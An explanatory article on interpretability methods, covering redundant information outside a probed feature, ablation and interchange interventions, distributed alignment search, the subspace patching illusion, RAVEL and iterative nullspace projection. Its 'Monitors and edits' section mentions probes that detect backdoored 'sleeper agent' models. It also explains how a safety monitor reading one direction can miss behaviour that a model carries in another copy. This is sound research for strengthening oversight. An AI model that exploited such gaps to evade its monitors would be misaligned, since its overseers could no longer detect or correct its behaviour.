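# Information outside a feature that still drives a neural network's predictions, and how to test for it

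## What it means for a feature to isolate the information a prediction uses

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers encode and how they lead to the output. In much of this work, researchers find something inside the network that tracks a property, such as whether a sentence is true, then change it and see the output change. They conclude that they have found the information the network relies on. That conclusion can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is right, because networks often hold the same information in more than one place.

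Researchers can, for example, steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request by changing a single direction in its internal state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this success does not imply that the direction "uniquely or exhaustively" captures how the model represents refusal. Other structures may have the same effect, and researchers may not have looked for them.

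### Representations, features and complements

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of numbers it computes for the input at that layer. This vector may have 128 entries in a small research model and several thousand in a large language model. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the input, and each layer adds its output to it. Two layers can add the same information in different directions.

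A feature is a direction, a subspace (the space that several directions span) or a learned unit in a representation that someone claims encodes a particular quantity. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, so a direction with no influence on behaviour would not count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" to mean only a subspace, and treats the subspace's meaning as an open empirical question. This geometric definition is better for discussing tests because it does not assume their result.

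The complement is everything in the representation apart from the feature. It is usually much larger than the feature. For example, if the feature is a single direction in a 768-dimensional representation, the complement has 767 dimensions. There is also some reason to expect the complement to contain copies of the feature's information. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to record chosen quantities in designated dimensions. The default expectation was that the model would record them there as trained, but keep redundant encodings in its other 3,056 dimensions and never depend on the designated ones.

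### Probes, interventions and bits

Researchers test whether a representation contains a quantity by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts the quantity from the representation. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the representation's entries. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it.

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by intervening on it. An ablation removes a component or a direction by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to a value from another input. For a direction *w* of length one, setting it to zero means replacing the representation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, which subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, replace the feature's value with its value on another input, and compare the output with the one their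 hypothesis predicts. Many papers use the term "activation patching" instead, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

The mutual information between A and B, written I(A;B), is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, on average. If A is a fair coin toss, I(A;B) is one bit when B always matches A and zero when B is independent of A.

### One label, written twice

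*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the smallest example of these failures. A label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often, and the representation contains two copies of it, *h* = (*y*, *y*). The network computes a score of 0.7 times the first coordinate plus 0.3 times the second, and predicts the sign of the score. Without intervention, the score always equals *y*, so the prediction is always right. The feature is the first coordinate, and the complement is the second.

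| Intervention | Representation | Score | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (*y*, *y*) | *y* | all correct |
| Swap the first coordinate with that of an input with the opposite label | (−*y*, *y*) | −0.4*y* | all flipped |
| Set the first coordinate to zero | (0, *y*) | 0.3*y* | all correct |
| Swap the second coordinate in the same way | (*y*, −*y*) | 0.4*y* | all correct |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | (*y*, 0) | 0.7*y* | all correct |
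| Set both to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | none possible |

Someone who ran only the swap on the first coordinate would report a perfect result, with every prediction following the feature, while someone who only set it to zero would report that the feature has no effect. Both measurements are correct. The swap introduces false evidence with a weight of 0.7, which outweighs the true evidence with its weight of 0.3. Setting the coordinate to zero only removes evidence, so the true evidence that remains is enough to determine the prediction.

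### Five claims about a feature

The dispute between these two imaginary researchers goes away once five claims are kept apart:

1. The quantity is readable from the feature: a probe that sees only the feature can recover it.
2. The feature is causally active: changing it changes the prediction.
3. The feature is sufficient: the prediction stays right when the feature is intact and the complement holds nothing informative.
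4. The feature is necessary: the prediction fails without it.
5. The feature isolates the information: it holds all the information about the quantity that the prediction uses, so the complement offers no alternative source.

The label can be read from the first coordinate, which is causally active and sufficient, but is not necessary and does not isolate the information. The second coordinate is also sufficient, since a score of 0.3*y* is enough, but it is not necessary.

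Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, and an intervention that induces it shows that intervening there works under the tested conditions, but neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified single-block model, sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on two generally unrelated quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough of a signal to flip the output, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them does not.

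Philosophers of causation call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells the standard case, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks and that single ablations therefore miss an unknown number of relevant components. But he notes that causes in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference to the size of the effect even when the outcome stays the same. In the two-copy example, zeroing the first coordinate leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the score from *y* to 0.3*y*.

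A feature's measured necessity therefore depends on the performance measure and the reference value. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance lost when the feature's value is replaced with a reference value. With zero as the reference, the first coordinate has a necessity of 0 if performance is measured by accuracy, but 0.7 if it is measured by the size of the correct score. With accuracy as the measure and a reference value taken from a randomly chosen input, half the predictions flip, so the necessity is 0.5. If the value comes from an input with the opposite label, the necessity is 1. The scores vary this much even though the coordinate is the same and the network is fully understood. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, holds that necessity and sufficiency have to be interpreted relative to the interventions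 and contexts tested.

The size of a feature's effect also doesn't show whether the feature isolates the information a prediction uses. Swapping the first coordinate moves the score by −1.4*y*, swapping the second moves it by −0.6*y*, and swapping both moves it by −2*y*. The effects add exactly in this example because the score is linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that they add to first order for any division of a state into orthogonal parts. The feature therefore accounts for 70% of the total effect, but the other 30% can still support the prediction alone, which the 70% figure doesn't reveal.

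A feature can also isolate the information a prediction uses even when a second copy of that information exists elsewhere. If the weights are changed to 1 and 0, the score equals the first coordinate. A probe can still read the label from the second coordinate, but the prediction doesn't use it, so the first coordinate now isolates the information the prediction uses. Jiang likewise observes that, in the two-number case, a new probe still succeeds after one coordinate is removed, but whether the model can still do the task depends on which coordinate the later computation uses.

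A feature can be both necessary and sufficient for a prediction without isolating the information the prediction uses. If the earlier network with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 abstains whenever its score is smaller than 0.5 in size, zeroing the first coordinate makes it abstain and zeroing the second does not, so the first coordinate is both necessary and sufficient. But swapping the first coordinate gives a score of −0.4*y*, because the complement still contributes. The network therefore abstains, whereas swapping a feature that isolated the label would have produced a confident wrong answer.

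Of the five claims, isolation is the one researchers most often assume without saying so. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), a position paper that audits published studies, lists such assumptions by method. They include the assumption, for activation patching, that the targeted components account for all causal pathways, and the assumption that an ablation removes the full representational content of the concept. Both are false in the two-copy example.

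### What can lie outside a feature

An exact second copy is the simplest thing a complement can hold, but it is awkward to detect with information measures. Each coordinate of *h* carries one bit about the label, and the two together also carry only one bit. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains that adding up the mutual information of two identical variables counts the same information twice. The second coordinate therefore adds zero bits once the first is known. A researcher who measured only what the complement adds to the feature would find no leakage, although the complement alone can determine every prediction.

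More often, the copy is probably weaker or noisier than the original. If the representation is (*y*, 0.1*y*), the copy is weak but perfectly reliable. It still carries a full bit, and removing the first coordinate leaves a score of 0.03*y*, which always has the right sign. If the second coordinate instead has full size but the wrong sign on one input in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. The intact network still makes no mistakes, because the first coordinate outweighs the errors, but zeroing the first coordinate lowers accuracy to 90%. That ten-point drop doesn't prove that the feature was necessary, since most of the predictions never needed it.

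The complement may also hold information that helps to predict the label but does not duplicate what the feature holds. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make a network more likely to output the name of a country. On a narrow set of inputs, their effects may be almost the same, though they respond to different things. Whether this counts as leakage depends on which information the feature is claimed to isolate, so a claim of isolation has to specify that information. If the claim is only that the feature encodes the presence of geographical terms, the political component is separate evidence and does not count against it. But if the claim is that the feature holds all the network's information about whether a country name comes next, it is false, because the political component holds some of that information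 too.

Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, has terms for these cases. It divides the information that two sources X and Y jointly contain about a target into redundant information, which is in both sources, unique information, which is in only one, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a small example. Z₂ is a bit of the target that both sources contain, so it is redundant. Z₁ is only in X, so it is unique. Z₃ is synergistic because X contains it only in a form scrambled with a random bit N, and Y contains N, so Z₃ can be fully recovered from both sources together but neither source alone gives any information about it.

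In these terms, an exact copy is wholly redundant with the feature. The 0.53 bits in the noisy copy above are also redundant, and the other 0.47 bits are unique to the feature. Other helpful information can be unique to the complement or synergistic with the feature. Synergy breaks the expected order of the five claims. If the label is the product of two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1, a network that multiplies them needs both, but no probe can read the label from either one alone. The decomposition does not give one agreed number of leaked bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that classical information theory does not determine how to measure redundancy, so each application has to add its own definition.

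### Leakage outside and leakage into a feature

Leakage outside the feature is information in the complement that is about the quantity and can drive the prediction. In work on concept-based models, which are networks that base their predictions on named concepts such as "black wings", leakage usually means nearly the opposite, namely information in a feature's own representation beyond the quantity the feature is named for.

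*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines two forms of this leakage into the feature. Task leakage occurs when the learned representation of a concept carries more information about the final label than the true concept does, that is, when I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ its learned representation and Y the label. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value of the first would. Suppose a network that identifies birds gave "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for blackbirds. Both scores mean that the wings are black, but the difference between them reveals the species.

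One kind of leakage makes an intervention change too much, and the other makes it change too little. If the first coordinate in the worked example is *y* + 0.1*z*, where *z* is an unrelated property of the input, swapping that coordinate changes *z* as well as the label *y*. If the complement contains a second copy of *y*, the same swap leaves that copy unchanged. A single feature can have both kinds of leakage.

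The terminology is even less clear when a model has a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries information to the label predictor alongside the concepts. This is plainly leakage outside the named concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga groups it with other leakage by treating the side channel as a shared concept representation that may carry both forms.

### Monitors and edits

For some purposes, a feature does not need to isolate the information a prediction uses. According to the sparse autoencoder survey, a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its mechanism fails. Detection may not require isolation either. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. They only needed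 the information to be present to raise an alarm.

A network can keep using information after a safety monitor stops detecting it. Suppose a monitor reads the first coordinate of the two-copy network, and further training or an unusual input pushes that coordinate to zero. The monitor then detects nothing, but the network still makes the same predictions from the second coordinate. Work on language models suggests that this is a practical concern. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing the single direction that a truth probe had found left the bit fully decodable from the complement. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components feed a probe and which feed the output. Ablating components that fed only the probe flipped the model's response in at most a quarter of cases. Ablating those that fed only the output flipped the response in every case but barely changed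 the probe's score, so a monitor built on such a probe could miss a complete change in behaviour.

Isolation matters most for edits meant to remove a concept. A bank might delete the direction that encodes an applicant's sex from its credit model. If the model has the structure of the worked example, the probe that found the direction now outputs zero for everyone, so a check with that probe passes. But the score still contains 0.3*y*, so the applicant's sex still affects who gets a loan. Jiang found the same problem in trained networks, where a new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the supposedly deleted quantity.

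## Showing that a feature is causally active, and what this leaves open

A claim of isolation concerns what lies outside a feature, but researchers testing it must first try to show that the feature itself is causally active. They choose a place in the network, find a candidate feature there, and then steer it, ablate it, and swap its value between inputs. They repeat these interventions with random directions for comparison. A feature can pass all these tests even when the network holds the same information elsewhere.

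### From a site to an interchange intervention

The place, or site, where researchers look for a feature limits what any later result can show. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that expands the representation at one position into a larger hidden layer and projects the result back into the residual stream. Everything the layers add at a position passes through the residual stream there, but information can bypass any single MLP. Makelov, Lange and Nanda therefore recommend searching for features in the residual stream (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Even there, other positions in the text may hold copies of the same information, which later attention heads can read.

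The candidate feature may come from a probe, from the difference between the average representations of two classes, from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned directions), or from a search for directions that change the output. These methods select for different properties. A probe finds a direction that predicts the quantity, but later layers may not use that direction. A search on the output finds a direction that can change the prediction, even if the network doesn't normally encode the quantity along it.

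Researchers steer a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, replacing *h* with *h* + α*w*. If the output changes, later layers respond to that direction at that strength. But the network's own activations may never vary that much along it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Scores can also shift without changing the network's behaviour. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, steered a language model with a subspace that carried information about ordering. The log-probability of the intended answer rose by 0.222, but the ranking of the answers did not change, even on examples chosen because their ranking should be easy to change.

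Ablation replaces a feature's value to test whether the prediction depends on the feature, and the result can vary with the replacement chosen. A drop in performance is evidence of dependence, though the researcher should check that performance on unrelated tasks does not drop as much. If performance does not drop, the network may still use the feature, as in the two-copy example.

Interchange interventions are a more demanding test because the hypothesis has to predict which output will follow, not just that the output will change. They also swap in a value that the network computed for some input.

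Changing the activations by the same amount along random directions shows whether an effect is specific to the feature or would follow from any disturbance that large. This comparison is weak for a feature found by optimisation, because the feature was selected from a vast number of directions, unlike a direction drawn at random. A fairer comparison is to run the same search where there should be nothing to find, such as in a layer with random weights.

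### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, turned the interchange intervention into a search method. Distributed alignment search looks for the subspace whose value, when swapped, changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and choose one of its variables. For the task of deciding whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), the variable might be whether *w* equals *x*.
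2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the representations *h*ᵇ and *h*ˢ.
3. Rotate both with an orthogonal matrix *R*, replace *k* coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotate back. The result is *h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*ᵇ + *DRh*ˢ], where *D* is a diagonal matrix with ones at the *k* swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
4. Run the rest of the network from *h*′. Separately, compute the output *c* that the algorithm gives for the base input when its variable takes the source's value.
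5. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to minimise −log *p*(*c* | *h*′) over many pairs, without changing the network's weights.
6. On new pairs, measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A small example shows why the rotation matters. A network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input vector by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first input of (0, 1) to 1 should make the output "true". But copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". The copy fails because the first input is encoded along a direction that involves both neurons. If the researcher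 undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate, and then rotates back, the output becomes "true".

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the equality task and on a language task about whether one sentence entails another. These perfect scores did not show what the features represented. In the language task, the subspace that seemed to represent entailment between two words turned out to contain separate representations of the two words' identities.

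The original method requires the researcher to choose *k*. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this choice with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace through a soft mask that gradually hardens during training. They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using the task of saying whether a price lies between two bounds. Two hypotheses, in which the model checks the price against one or both bounds, reached interchange accuracies at or above the model's task accuracy of 85%. Two others, based on the midpoint of the interval and on the interval as a whole, peaked at about 72%. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the accuracies were about 50% for the first pair and 60% for the second, so the second pair peaked only about 12 points above its baseline.

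High interchange accuracy shows that a subspace can override the rest of the representation, but the rest may still be informative. In the two-copy example, swapping the first coordinate flips every prediction, even though the second could support them all. This would still happen if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

The training objective has the same gap. It includes no run in which the subspace is missing or uninformative, so it doesn't directly penalise leaving a usable copy outside the subspace. It does discourage this somewhat indirectly, because −log *p* keeps falling as the subspace increasingly outweighs the rest of the representation. This favours drawing a copy into the subspace if the copy is at the same site and *k* is large enough. But the search can't include a copy at another position in the text or on a path that bypasses the site.

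### The subspace patching illusion

A subspace can also pass an interchange test even if the network doesn't normally use it to carry the information. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. A swap along a direction works only if the two inputs have different values along it and changes along it affect later layers. A direction can meet these conditions through two unrelated components, one that differs between the inputs and another that affects later layers.

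Let *d* be a unit direction that differs between inputs A and B but that all later layers ignore. Let *m* be a perpendicular unit direction that is dormant, meaning that it takes the same value on both inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Their combination is *v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2. A swap from A into B along *v* adds (*v*·*h*ᴬ − *v*·*h*ᴮ)*v* to *h*ᴮ. Since *m* has the same value on both inputs, the bracket equals (*d*·*h*ᴬ − *d*·*h*ᴮ)/√2. If *W* is the matrix through which the next layer reads the representation, then *Wd* = 0 and the layer's output changes by

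½(*d*·*h*ᴬ − *d*·*h*ᴮ)*Wm*.

The swap has turned the difference along the ignored direction, *d*, into a change along the dormant one, *m*. Swapping along either direction alone would do nothing, because later layers ignore *d* and the value along *m* would not change.

Makelov and colleagues give a three-neuron example. The input *x* produces the hidden representation (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first neuron plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The network therefore outputs *x*, and the signal seems to run through the third neuron. Replacing the representation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from another input *x*′ gives ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*). The output is then (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′, exactly as if the input were *x*′, although the third neuron still holds *x*.

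Steering and ablation do not expose the problem either. Adding to the activation along this direction changes the output, and setting that component to zero gives (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), whose output is zero for every input. A probe can also read *x* from the direction, so by all these tests it looks like the feature the network uses. Replacing both of the first two neurons' values with those from input *x*′ does reveal the problem, because the representation becomes (*x*′, 0, *x*) and the output stays at *x*.

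Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on indirect object identification. In this task the model reads, for example, that Mary and John went to a store, and has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little.

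They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in each of two places, the hidden layer of that MLP and the residual stream after layer 8, and tested each direction on names and sentence templates not used in the search. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions in the hidden layer has no effect on the output. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they used the subspace that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

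| What the swap replaced | Fall in the right name's lead | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP: the direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything at the last position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

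The lead is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, before it converts them to probabilities. A fall of 100% erases the lead, and a larger fall means the wrong name scores higher on average. In the MLP, removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects on the lead. But swapping the single direction there flipped more predictions than swapping the whole activation at that position, so an optimised feature can have a larger effect than the natural activation that contains it.

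The comparison with random weights casts the most doubt on the MLP feature. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction there, and it affected the model's behaviour even more strongly. Such a direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned. They argue that similar directions are likely in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because its hidden layer receives a transformed copy of the signal and it can write in the direction that the later component reads.

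Their other experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 40 pairs of facts across eight relations, they searched for a direction in an MLP that would change one answer into the other, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome (conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). The directions they found changed the answers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect.

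The factual recall result extends to edits of a model's weights. The ROME method overwrites a fact with a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 an intervention on one direction closely approximates a ROME edit, and that this intervention also relies on the part of the direction that does not affect the output. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

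### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They think these swaps reveal facts about distributed representations. Atticus Geiger, the lead author of distributed alignment search, is an author of both this reply and the conference version of the illusion paper.

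Their main technical objection is that the proposed test also rejects the direction everyone considers right, which in the three-neuron network is the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). For a swap from *x*′ = 5 into *x* = 1, the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, while the remaining part raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

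This objection depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length, which is where the 20% comes from. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. After rescaling to that length, the same swap gives an output of 5 and keeps the whole effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the toy network still can't show whether the test works. Its single output responds to only one direction, so removing the ignored part of the illusory direction leaves that one direction, and the illusory direction passes too. GPT-2's MLP has 768 output dimensions, so different directions can leave different parts for the test to distinguish.

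The reply is stronger on the evidence from real models. The model gets the task right 91.6% of the time, but interchange accuracy is only 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the other measure, how far the right name's lead falls, can mislead. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by about half but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half the lead matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone. Both points are fair, but the second supports only the claim that the direction has some influence on the answer, not that it controls it.

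The factual recall experiment is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues object that it fits a direction to a single pair of facts and tests it on the same pair, so the search only has to find some way to produce one fixed answer. Makelov and colleagues themselves report that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The experiment shows that an unconstrained search can produce a convincing result at the wrong site, but it provides little evidence about a direction that generalises to new inputs.

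The two sides also disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Wu and colleagues say the toy network computes *x* − *x* + *x*, and that either positive term can be seen as the copy that reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. But they reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, and that so many MLPs are unlikely to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

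This dispute doesn't affect the central warning that a successful swap shows that the network can respond to a subspace, but not that the network normally sends the information through it. Under either description, the old value of *x* remains in the toy network's third neuron after the swap. The dispute also doesn't change the practical advice, which is to search in the residual stream, test on new inputs, and check whether swapping the whole component has a similar effect.

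### What RAVEL measures as isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores whether a feature controls one attribute without affecting others. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and continent. Its test sets contain either entities or prompt templates not used in the search for the feature, which guards against the overfitting in the factual recall experiment.

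Suppose a researcher has a feature for "continent" and replaces its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", and the Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the intended change. The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French", and the Iso score is the share of swaps that leave the answers for other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of Cause and Iso.

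Iso measures whether the swap disturbs other attributes, which would indicate that information about them has leaked into the feature. Despite its name, it does not test whether the feature is the only source of its own attribute. If the model holds "continent" twice and the feature contains the stronger copy, the swap can produce "Asia" every time without changing the language. Cause, Iso and Disentangle would then all be 1, although the second copy could still supply "Europe" if someone deleted the feature. A low Cause score might come from a strong copy elsewhere or from a badly chosen feature, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

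For related attributes, a high Iso score implies that information remains outside the feature. A city's country determines its continent. If the model still answers "France" after the continent feature is swapped, it must have information about the country outside that feature, and this information implies "Europe". This doesn't show that the model uses the information when asked for the continent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent two attributes separately enough for any feature to score 1 on both Cause and Iso.

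### Swaps that create unnatural representations

An interchange intervention takes each part of the new representation from a real input, but the network may never produce that combination itself. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose the natural representations of a class fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin, with the source at (*r*, 0) and the target at (0, *r*). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it is √2 times *r* from the centre. With enough swaps, the procedure also produces points outside almost any other shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

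They also found such departures in practice with three methods: moving representations along the difference between class means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered representations differed more from the natural ones than two natural samples differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these methods are invalid. A departure that has no effect on later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the output, although it may undermine a claim about an intermediate calculation. Other departures can activate pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, and the output may then confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason. The subspace patching illusion is an example, because a dormant direction by definition doesn't vary across natural inputs.

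Redundancy makes unnatural combinations hard to avoid. If a network always records a quantity twice, the two copies agree on every natural input, so swapping only one of them produces a mismatch that never occurs naturally. The output then shows only which copy has more influence.

Grant and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls altered representations towards natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced the mismatch between the two without lowering interchange accuracy. In principle, the term should also favour subspaces that include every copy at the site, because leaving one out produces an unnatural combination, but it cannot add copies at other sites.

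### Four kinds of evidence that can come apart

A feature may also pass several tests on one prompt and fail when a researcher moves it to another. Quirke examined attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. The study separates four kinds of evidence, which the case of clock-time arithmetic in Qwen illustrates:

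| Evidence | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Set the five selected heads to zero | The right answer's log-probability falls by 1.875 on this task and by at most 0.486 on others |
| Decodability | Classify the type of task from the selected heads' outputs | Accuracy of 0.77 to 0.91 across Qwen's tasks |
| Ablation reversal | Restore the leading head's own value after ablation | Restoring it in the prompt repairs 0.82 of the damage, and restoring it in the answer repairs 0.06 |
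| Cross-prompt transfer | Move that head's value from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition answer's log-probability rises by 1.209, but a control prompt with the same operation as the target raises it by 1.338 |

The control prompt, which also asked for subtraction, had a slightly larger effect than the addition prompt's rise of 1.209, so the head seems to have carried broad context from one prompt to the other. Without the control, the rise would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads whose value in the prompt repaired most of the ablation damage, but none of them transferred its operation cleanly.

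A similar failure occurred with a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction very well in problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. Adding this direction to the model's representation produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the true rate. The result was the same for (*a* ± *b*) + *c*.

These negative results are limited because the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the method can miss a state that exists. Quirke checked the method's sensitivity in small transformers trained to add and subtract. Only one of three training runs produced a compact state that could override the operation. In that run, the intervention succeeded 94% of the time, against 33% for the best random direction of the same size. That state was in the residual stream, so the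 check does not show that the test would detect one in an attention head of a large model.

Quirke took a function vector, a direction that encodes a task and is extracted from examples of it, and added it to prompts that did not specify the task. Success on a comparison task rose from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, the same vector never succeeded. The vector could supply a missing task but could not override an instruction in the prompt. A search that selects features by whether they can override conflicting information would therefore reject this vector. It would also accept a feature that overrides such information, even if that information could support the prediction without the feature.

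## Removing a quantity from a representation and checking that it is gone

A feature can pass every test in the previous section while a second copy of its quantity lies untouched in the complement. To find such a copy, researchers remove the feature and then try to read the quantity again. This refit check has four steps:

1. Remove the feature from the representations of a set of inputs.
2. Train a new probe on the edited representations.
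3. Score the new probe on edited representations kept out of its training.
4. Compare its score with the scores of probes trained in the same way on shuffled labels, which show what chance looks like with that amount of data.

In the two-copy example, projecting out the first coordinate of (*y*, *y*) leaves (0, *y*). A probe that reads only the first coordinate now outputs zero for every input, but a new probe can recover the label perfectly from the second coordinate.

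If the new probe succeeds, the representation still contains information about the quantity. A failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different kind of probe, or the same kind trained on more data, might still succeed.

The outcome also depends on which direction the researcher removes. When the representation is (*y*, *y*), any two weights that sum to one recover the label exactly. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would weight both copies equally, giving the direction (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes both copies.

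### Removing directions until probes fail

When a new probe succeeds, the researcher can remove its direction too and try again. Repeating this is called iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. (A probe's nullspace is the set of representations to which it gives a score of zero.) Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, describe it as a loop that starts with *P* = *I*, a projection that changes nothing, and repeats two steps:

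1. Train a probe *θ* to predict the quantity from *Ph*.
2. Replace *P* with *P*(*I* − *θθ*ᵀ/*θ*ᵀ*θ*), which removes the direction *θ* as well.

Researchers usually stop the loop when a new probe does no better than chance. In the two-copy example, if the first probe uses only the first coordinate, the loop takes two rounds, and the representation changes from (*y*, *y*) to (0, *y*) to (0, 0).

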